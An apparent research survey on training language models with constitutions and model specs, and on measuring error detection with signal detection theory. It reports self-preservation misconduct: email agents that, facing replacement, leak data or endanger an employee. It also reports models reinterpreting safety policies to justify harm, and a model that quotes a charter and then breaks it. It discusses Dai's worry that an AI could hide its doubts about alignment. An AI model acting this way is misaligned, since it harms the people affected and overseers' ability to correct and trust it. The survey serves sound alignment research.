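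This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and conduct separately. For example, if the documents teach facts about the constitution and the stories among them teach good behaviour, a model that trained on more of both would score higher on recall and conduct, even if its knowledge of the constitution did not affect its behaviour. Comparing models that had trained on the same amount of text would reduce this problem.

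In the same research, reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open questions about values. Their answers also depended on whether the question was "What does Claude think?" or "What do you think?". This gap remained after training on high-quality examples, and Claude Opus 4.5 shows it too. A model with this gap has learned what Claude is supposed to believe better than it has learned to answer as Claude.

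The instructions for writing the documents specified a variety of tones, including criticism of the constitution, but any quotation from Claude had to agree with the constitution completely. A model trained on this corpus therefore practises predicting other people's objections, but sees Claude object only as far as the constitution itself allows. The research doesn't report whether this affects the model's own ability to criticise the constitution.

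### One set of preferences, two explanations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated reasons from conclusions more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A *model spec* is a document, like Anthropic's constitution, that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they added a stage that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing the spec and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning then trains the model on demonstrations of the behaviour.

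In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the chats were the same, the difference must have come from the earlier documents.

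The explanation a model learns can determine how it extends a conclusion to new cases. But the experiment worked with either explanation, so it is no evidence that the models evaluated the one they received. Both explanations fit the cheeses, so the models had little reason to reject the one they were given. A spec that recommended cream cheese for being rare and expensive would have tested whether a model notices when a reason doesn't support the conclusion.

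The researchers then wrote a spec about a more serious problem, self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. In the tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee.

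| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations were short conversations with no tools and no threat of replacement, so the models had to apply the lesson to a very different setting. The documents made the biggest difference when there were few demonstrations. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misconduct fell to almost zero with or without the documents. That comparison used a single training run, and it can't show which method is better because both scored near zero.

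In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader worried that a model that already knows it is an AI assistant might take the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. The researchers replied that they normally apply their method before the model has learned to be an assistant. For the misconduct tests, however, they had used models that were already assistants, to find out whether the method would help with finished products.

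### Reasons compared with more rules

Explanations also make a spec longer and more detailed, which might help even if the model ignored the reasons. Li and colleagues controlled for this by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into subrules until it was as long as the second. All three had the same amount of training text.

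Both longer specs reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, so some of the apparent benefit of giving reasons may come from describing the desired behaviour more fully.

Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing what the researchers call *policy misuse*, where a model reinterprets its own safety policies to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misuse rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%, so explanations had little room to improve on subrules.

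Policy misuse is a kind of faulty argument, since the model cites a rule to support something the rule was meant to prevent. The explanations made models less likely to write such arguments, but that doesn't show that they would reject one written by somebody else. Sun and colleagues found that models with nearly perfect scores at solving mathematics problems often accepted bad arguments for the answers.

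### Endorsing a charter while breaking it

In an independent test, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*) found that these effects can be fragile. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about a charter that has rules for ranking qualified crews, such as by who has had the fewest voyages this year, but nothing about cost. Other models read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

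The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples where the charter and the budget favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, that figure fell to 13%.

In ordinary conversation, the two models recalled the charter about equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate. So a model can keep recommending a set of principles after a small amount of training has led it to act against them. The correlation that Kutasov and colleagues found between recall and conduct may hold only if later training doesn't conflict with the constitution.

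In a version with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They could learn more by showing the model its own assignment and asking whether the charter permits it. The charter nearly always singles out one crew, so this question has a right answer. The test would show whether the model detects a breach of the charter, but not whether it could find a fault in the charter itself.

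Reading about a rule also only partly replaced examples of it. The fine-tuning data never relied on two of the charter's seven clauses. A 110-billion-parameter GLM model followed those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. For a Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

These experiments mostly used one training run per condition, and the charter is a list of procedures, which needs less justification than a rule against blackmail. Developers may also have better methods than the public ones. Still, the results fit other reports. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI where the effects of such documents tended to disappear during reasoning training, but Kutasov and colleagues found that they survived reinforcement learning on harmlessness. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents don't protect a model from becoming broadly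 misaligned after it learns to exploit its rewards.

### The constitution as an answer key

In Anthropic's rewriting step, Claude detected errors by comparing each piece of advice with a section of the constitution, and it changed whatever didn't fit. Without this step, the training had almost no effect. The constitution was the standard for correctness, so if one of its sections were mistaken, the same procedure would bring the advice closer to the mistake.

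Tests of conduct can't reveal such a mistake either, because they apply the same principles. A model that never blackmails anyone gets a perfect score whether it has thought about blackmail or merely avoids it. Few people would object to this, since hardly anyone thinks a model should blackmail engineers. The problem is more serious for principles that reasonable people dispute, such as how far a model should defer to the person using it.

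The published transcripts do contain some criticism of rules. The assistant that refused to falsify data also called its managers' metric inadequate, and the instructions behind that response had encouraged it to speak up. But the rule it criticised belonged to the fictional company, and the dilemma was written to make the rule look unfair. This example doesn't show whether a model would criticise a rule in its own constitution.

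### Carlsmith on extending concepts

People find errors in ethical principles without an answer key. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the usual method. A philosopher proposes a general principle, compares it with intuitive judgements about particular cases, and revises the principle or the judgements when they conflict. The aim is a *reflective equilibrium*, in which principles and judgements fit together. For example, somebody who has always eaten meat may decide that eating meat is wrong because it conflicts with their other beliefs about animals.

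The same method works outside ethics. Suppose we define knowledge as justified true belief. A woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes that it is three o'clock. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it, but most people would deny that she knows the time. So either the definition or the judgement about her is wrong.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is giving his own views here, argues that AIs will have to reason like this because they will face cases that no training example covers. His main example is manipulation. An advanced AI might predict that a person will answer one way if it phrases a question gently and the opposite way if it phrases it bluntly. It can't find out which phrasing is manipulative by asking the person, because it would have to choose a phrasing for that question too. It has to extend the human concept of manipulation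 to a situation that people have never faced.

He divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI must be able to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and it must actually reason that way. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, so disposition worries him more. He calls the goal "human-like" philosophy because some questions, such as whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, may have no objectively correct answer.

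On this view, a model could detect only the errors in its principles that careful people would eventually find. This makes the ability hard to train. A developer can grade a forecast once the event has happened, but no later event shows whether an ethical conclusion was right. Researchers can study changes in moral opinion, but a new consensus may also be wrong. Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of skilled people extending a concept to a live case, improving human and machine evaluation of such reasoning, and observing what AIs conclude when given the chance to reflect on their own values. Anthropic's advice data is somewhat like the first suggestion, except that Claude wrote the examples.

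He also limits the claim, saying that a model doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing people or escaping its developers' control is wrong. He would first build AIs that reliably avoid such acts, then use them to help with the harder questions, though he concedes that those about manipulation may need answers sooner.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic about capability. It argues that philosophy can advance quickly because it requires no experiments, and that AIs can probably imitate whatever allows humans to know philosophical truths. But Forethought concedes that the right ways of reasoning may be different where nobody can verify the answers. This matters here because nearly all successful training in error detection has been in mathematics, where answers can be verified.

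Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, replied to Carlsmith that these methods may not be enough. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and has no reliable foundation, and a highly capable AI could learn to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses. An AI might also seem competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. People disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong, and an AI that copied those methods would copy the mistakes. Dai fears that society could come to depend on AIs that surpass people at most things but reason badly about values. One answer is that people wouldn't give power to AIs they knew were bad at philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics, but this assumes that people could recognize bad philosophy.

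Another reader objected that some philosophers reject reflective equilibrium because it gives weight to intuitions that may be mere prejudice, and that training AIs to use it would build that mistake into them. Carlsmith had said only that philosophers typically use this method.

### Dai on training that suppresses doubt

Dai also argues that training an AI to be aligned with humans could damage its ability to reason about ethics. Philosophers haven't settled what values are or whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain. If there are objective moral truths, perhaps an AI should follow them even when they conflict with human wishes. If an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse after long reflection, an AI's real values may differ from ours. As long as either view might be right, the AI can't be certain that it should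 do what humans want.

If an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its behaviour, reasoning that leads it to doubt its alignment may make it behave in a less aligned way, and training will discourage that reasoning. Dai describes three possible results. The AI might adopt the view that there are no objective moral truths, because this fits best with serving humans. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and hide them.

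In the first two cases, the AI would have lost the ability to find errors in its principles, or would fail to use it where it matters most. In the third, it would detect the errors and stay silent, so no one could tell from its answers alone that it had seen anything wrong.

One reply to Dai is that uncertainty about the nature of values needn't create uncertainty about which values to hold. A person can be unsure whether morality is objective and still be confident that torture is wrong. Another is that developers could have one system do philosophical research without applying the results to itself, while others simply follow instructions. The person who proposed this wasn't sure it would remove the conflict. A third is that a philosophically careful AI might sometimes refuse a request out of moral uncertainty, but that this would be a good outcome so long as the AI does nothing drastic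 as a result.

Dai's argument is strongest against training that demands complete certainty. If there is even a small chance that human wishes are the wrong guide, a model shouldn't be 100% sure that it should follow them. But training mostly rewards what a model writes and does, and a model that is 99% confident in its principles will usually act like one that is certain. Training discourages doubt only where it changes the model's answers or actions, so the damage could be narrower than Dai fears.

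Anthropic's experiments give some support to both sides. The most effective instructions told the assistant to admit uncertainty and argue against unjust rules, so training for good conduct doesn't have to reward false confidence. They also told it to leave the final decision to humans, and none invited it to question that. A model trained on the results might express doubt about many things but not about its own deference, which resembles Dai's second possibility. Developers may have good reasons to want this because, as Carlsmith notes, an AI that argues itself out of deferring to humans could also argue itself out of honesty.

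Neither the replies nor the experiments show whether such training makes a model worse at finding mistakes. If Dai is right, a trained model should miss more flaws in arguments for the principles it was taught than in equally flawed arguments for other principles. Researchers could test for this without settling which principles are correct.

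## How to build a test of error detection

A test of Dai's prediction would have to show that training makes a model miss flaws it would otherwise have found, and rule out that the model still detects them but has become less likely to report them. Earlier studies contain most of the parts of such a test, but none combines them all.

### What a missed error could mean

A model that accepts an error may be unable to detect it, may detect it without reporting it, or may have come to believe the false claim. The table shows how well each kind of test can distinguish these explanations.

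| Test | What training had taught | What was wrong | Who supplied the truth | What the results can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted facts (Slocum and colleagues) | The false claim | A claim | The researchers, who wrote the falsehood | Belief from a pretence that stops on request |
| TruthfulQA (Lin and colleagues) | What people write online | The model's own answer | The researchers, from cited sources | Nothing, since a false answer fits all three |
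| Published papers (Son and colleagues) | Possibly the paper and its correction | An equation, proof or figure | The papers' authors, who admitted the errors | Nothing, since a miss fits all three |
| Flawed judge (Hofstätter and colleagues) | False answers about fruit | An answer | The labels before the researchers flipped them | Inability from the other two |
| Quirky models (Mallen and colleagues) | Wrong answers when the prompt names Bob | The model's own answer | The correct labels | Inability from the other two, using a probe |
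| VAIR (Sun and colleagues) | How to reach the right answer | The reasoning | The researchers, who altered the solutions | Belief in a false answer from the other two |
| Retraction (Yang and Jia) | Facts that contradict the answer | The model's own answer | The model's replies in other conversations | Missing knowledge from other causes |
| Proof verifiers (Kong and colleagues) | Experts' verdicts on proofs | A step in a proof | Mathematicians | Nothing, since a miss fits all three |

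The ethical studies aren't in the table because none of them asked a model to find an error. The fruit experiment comes closest to a complete test, since Hofstätter and colleagues compared models trained with and without the falsehoods and showed them right and wrong answers. But the models only had to reply yes or no, so nobody could check whether they had identified what was wrong.

### Measuring before and after training

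A trained model's score alone doesn't show what the training changed. Researchers need to give the original model the same items first and choose falsehoods it usually rejects. If the original model already accepts a false claim, it has no ability to detect that error for the training to remove.

Researchers can implant the falsehoods by training one copy of the model on synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues found that such documents work better when they state the claim directly and are consistent with a world where it is true, and that realism matters much less. Another copy should train on the same number of documents about true claims. If that copy also gets worse at finding errors, the falsehoods aren't the cause.

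One implanted claim is too few, however many questions researchers ask about it, because a model's answers about the same claim tend to be correlated. Twenty claims with ten questions each are much more informative than one claim with 200 questions.

Each false item needs a true one of similar length and style. A model could tell the misprinted pendulum formula, T = 2π√(g/L), from the correct one just because the correct one is more familiar. The set should therefore also include true statements that look odd, such as T = 2π/√(g/L), and false ones that look ordinary, such as "a heavier bob makes a pendulum swing faster".

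The true items must also contain everything a reader needs to verify them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the models rejected many sound recommendations, citing the missing names in about 60% of these false alarms. The models stopped making this complaint once the researchers labelled the reviews.

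### Lost discrimination and greater reluctance

After training, a model may flag fewer false items because it has become worse at telling them from true ones, or because it now objects less readily to anything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that every item gives the judge some amount of evidence of an error, and that the judge objects when the evidence passes a threshold. The amounts form a bell curve for true items and a second bell curve of the same width, usually further along, for false items. The *sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

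d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. If a model objects to true and false items equally often, d′ is 0.

Suppose that before training, a model flags 80% of false items and 10% of true ones. The table gives two possible results after training. Its last column is −z(false-alarm rate), which is the distance from the average true item to the threshold.

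| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| After, with lost discrimination | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| After, with greater reluctance | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Either way, the model now misses 70% of the false items. If it still flags 10% of the true items, its threshold hasn't moved, so the training must have made the false items harder to distinguish from the true ones. If it flags only 1% of the true items, most of the change comes from a higher threshold. With d′ still at 2.1, a model with that false-alarm rate would flag about 42% of the false items. The higher threshold therefore accounts for 38 of the 50 points that the hit rate lost, and weaker discrimination for the other 12.

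Many papers report the *criterion*, c, instead of this threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it as −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. In the example of lost discrimination, c rises from 0.2 to 0.9 only because the midpoint has moved. A researcher looking only at c might mistake the rise for reluctance.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it can fall without any loss of ability to detect errors. In the restaurant audits, Chen and colleagues attached an account of the checks that the recommending assistant claimed to have made. As this account became more detailed, the auditors' accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because they rejected more of the sound recommendations (60% instead of 39%). They still caught at least 99% of the bad ones, and d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. But d′ is imprecise when hit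 rates are this close to 100%, so the experiment is better evidence that the auditors' threshold moved than that their discrimination stayed the same.

The formula fails at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of objections and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study of people trying to identify AI teammates. Small samples make d′ imprecise even at less extreme rates. In the example of greater reluctance, a false-alarm rate of 1% might mean one objection to 100 true items. Two objections would lower d′ from 1.8 to 1.5, and none would raise it to about 2.1 after the correction. A test therefore needs several hundred true items to detect reluctance.

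The two curves may also have different widths, in which case d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. To avoid this problem, researchers can ask for a confidence rating with each verdict, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes. They can then calculate hit and false-alarm rates at several levels of confidence, and use these to calculate the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the shape of the curves.

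### What the untrained falsehoods add

A fall in d′ on the implanted claims could mean that the model has learned those claims, or that it has become worse at finding errors of any kind. To tell which, the test needs to include falsehoods that were not in the training data, some on the same subject and some on other subjects.

For a model trained on the misprinted formula, the claim about the heavier bob is an untrained falsehood on the same subject, and "sound travels faster in air than in water" is an untrained falsehood on a different subject. Suppose that before training, the model flagged 80% of each of the three kinds of false item and 10% of their true counterparts. After training, it flags only 30% of texts containing the misprint, still with 10% false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. If its results on the other two claims haven't changed, the damage is limited to the claim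 it was taught. If it has become worse on the heavier bob but not on sound, the training has affected its judgement of pendulums more widely. If d′ has fallen to 0.8 on all three, the training has weakened its error detection in general, which is enough to explain its difficulty with the misprint. Sutradhar and Roger found a general effect of this kind in models that became worse at recognising fictional names after being trained on one falsehood.

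The d′ for the implanted claims can also be negative. If the model flags the misprint 10% of the time and the correct formula 60% of the time, d′ is about −1.5. Reluctance to flag errors can't explain this, because a bias towards one answer cannot push d′ below zero. Laubrock makes this point in *Represented but misread* (2026) about language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A negative d′ on the implanted claims, together with normal results on everything else, suggests that the model believes the falsehood or consistently acts as if it did.

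A test needs more than one untrained subject, because training can affect different judgements in opposite ways. Laubrock compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. This training lowered d′ for judging the authorship of German texts by 0.34 on average, but several models that had been poor at judging the truth of statements containing a negation got better at it.

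### Asking neutrally and with a warning

A neutral request gives the model no reason to expect an error. For example, under the standard prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the model is told to analyze a solution and judge it correct or incorrect. A warned request adds that the text may contain a mistake. Researchers need to use both requests on both true and false items, or they can't tell whether the warning helped the model find errors or only made it object more.

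Suppose the trained model flags 30% of false items and 1% of true ones when asked neutrally, and 65% and 8% when warned. Its d′ is about 1.8 both times, so the warning only lowered its threshold for flagging. If the warning instead raised the rate for false items from 30% to 80% while the rate for true items stayed at 10%, d′ would rise from 0.8 to 2.1. The model would then have kept the ability to detect the errors, since the warning contained no information about the subject. If d′ stays low with and without the warning, the model may be unable to detect the errors, may believe them, or may be concealing what it detects even when warned.

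The warning should be the only difference between the prompts. The paper on verifying proofs also includes a strict prompt, which tells the model not to fill in gaps and to quote the proof a few sentences at a time. If a model did better with this prompt, the reason might be the method of checking rather than the model being more suspicious.

The same warning may also affect the original and trained models differently. Laubrock told models what proportion of the texts were AI-written. If that proportion rises from 10% to 50%, the odds that a given text is AI-written rise ninefold. The base models adjusted their answers too little, and most of the assistants adjusted theirs too much. A higher hit rate after a warning may therefore only mean that the trained model reacts more strongly to warnings, which is another reason to compare d′.

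### Asking where the error is

A model can reject a faulty text for a reason unrelated to the fault. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured how often this happens. They wrote proofs in a simple logical language whose rules fit in a prompt, so a program could check every step instead of a person or another model.

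In one test, 53 of 300 proofs contained a false step. All 300 conclusions followed from their premises, so a model couldn't find the faulty proofs just by checking the conclusions. The table shows how often four models rejected the proofs and how often they correctly identified the false step. The figures in the last column are estimates based on the models' overall scores, except the one for GPT-5.2.

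| Model | Faulty proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected and right step named | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98% | 91% | About 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 64% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 8% | About 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2% | About 98% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest hit rate of the four models, but it and Claude Sonnet 4 also had high false-alarm rates because they rejected nearly every proof, including valid ones. GPT-5.2's verdicts were much better, with a d′ of about 2.5, yet it failed to name the false step in about 30% of the faulty proofs it rejected. The test revealed this weakness only because it asked the models to locate the error.

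Arkoudas and Batzoglou's label for the score on verdicts alone, "guessing only", is too harsh on a model like GPT-5.2, which couldn't have separated faulty proofs from sound ones so well by guessing. It may have noticed a later step that failed because of the false one. In another of their tests, with 150 faulty proofs and 150 sound ones, a model also lost the point if it named a real error that wasn't the first, or put the right error in the wrong category. OpenAI's o3 scored 92% for its verdicts and 82% under these stricter rules. GPT-4o fell from 51%, which is no better than chance, to 23%.

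On much longer proofs, with 720 to 987 steps, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the four models tested. It got 69% of its verdicts right, but calling every proof sound would have scored 82%. Requiring the models to name the error lowered their scores by only 2 to 4 points, because when they failed, they had usually already given the wrong verdict.

When no program can check the location, the score depends on who decides whether an objection describes the known error, as it did for Zhang and Abernethy. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) offers one solution. It instructs the judge, a language model, to reduce the known error to its essence, such as the exact false statement or the missing condition, before comparing the objection with it. This should prevent the judge from accepting an objection just because it concerns the same part of the proof.

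A test should ask the model for its reasons, even if it also repeats the question. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), models that checked whether texts followed instructions gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but their reasons varied much more.

### Planting errors in accepted arguments

In fields without an agreed list of right answers, such as ethics, researchers can still plant an error in an argument that experts accept. They then know that the altered argument is faulty, whether or not its conclusion is true.

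A test of Dai's prediction might include this altered argument: "Lies damage trust. This remark damaged trust. So this remark was a lie." The conclusion doesn't follow, because other things damage trust too. Researchers could plant the same mistake in arguments for the principles a model was taught and in arguments for other principles, then compare d′ for the two groups before and after training.

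Recent benchmarks of AI peer review show how much scores depend on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, so a benchmark with more omissions would have produced lower scores. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) does so by having the models review a clean copy of each paper and three copies with errors that range from subtle to blatant.

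In these benchmarks, as in the one by Xi and colleagues, a model may recognise a change from the original paper, and planted errors may be unlike the ones people make. Accepted arguments can also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, so the test may count a correct objection to the clean copy as a false alarm.

Explicit objections are better evidence of error detection than grades. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), graders marked an unchanged project and seven copies with one planted error each. Only the copy with invented data scored much lower than the original. In another copy, the project's paper claimed a causal effect, but its statistical model estimated only an association. From the grade alone, we can't tell whether the graders missed this error or noticed it and took off very little.

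### Looking for contradictions

Researchers can also ask a model related questions and look for answers that can't all be true. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes this for cases where nobody knows the right answer. For example, if a model gives a 40% chance that something will happen by 2030 and a 30% chance that it will happen by 2040, at least one of the estimates is wrong. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to whole sets of answers by finding the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the set consistent.

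A contradiction between two of a model's answers shows that it made an error, but not that it can detect one. To test detection, researchers would have to show the model both answers and ask which is wrong. Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran a similar test on nine leading models. They took one false step from each faulty proof a model had written and asked the same model whether the step was valid. The models rejected every step and gave counterexamples. Because the test included no valid steps, it doesn't show how often the models would wrongly reject one.

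A model may seem to contradict itself because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the answers. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions to exclude both causes and asked each one 20 times. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always took a single position. Models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves much more often, although mixing in ordinary data restored consistency in the few cases the researchers tried. If a model with an implanted falsehood contradicts itself, the cause may therefore be the narrow training rather than the falsehood. Comparing it with a copy trained on true documents instead would help to test this.

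Like semantic entropy, the method misses any falsehood that a model repeats consistently. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) therefore measures consistency separately for right and wrong answers, but this requires an answer key.

### Waiting for corrections

A third substitute for an answer key is a set of published results that somebody corrected after the model's training cutoff. These errors are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed, which may be easier to find than most. The results used as correct examples are less certain, since a result that nobody has corrected may still be wrong. Corrections also take time, and developers may replace the model before researchers have collected enough of them.

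### When the test becomes training data

Publishing a test lets other researchers check it, but later models may train on its items and score higher without getting better at detecting errors. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 0.8. A new version memorises the answers to 40% of the items and performs the same as before on the rest. Its hit rate rises to 70%, its false-alarm rate falls to 12%, and its d′ doubles to 1.7.

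Litvak released all the papers, errors and model outputs, so developers could train models on his benchmark. One remedy is to publish the method and some examples but keep most of the items secret. Another is to write new items for each model, which is easy for Arkoudas and Batzoglou's formal proofs because a program can generate and check them. New items don't help if a developer has trained a model on thousands of others made in the same way, since the model may have learned to recognise that kind of planted error without getting better at finding others. Researchers can test for this by adding a type of error that no published version contains.
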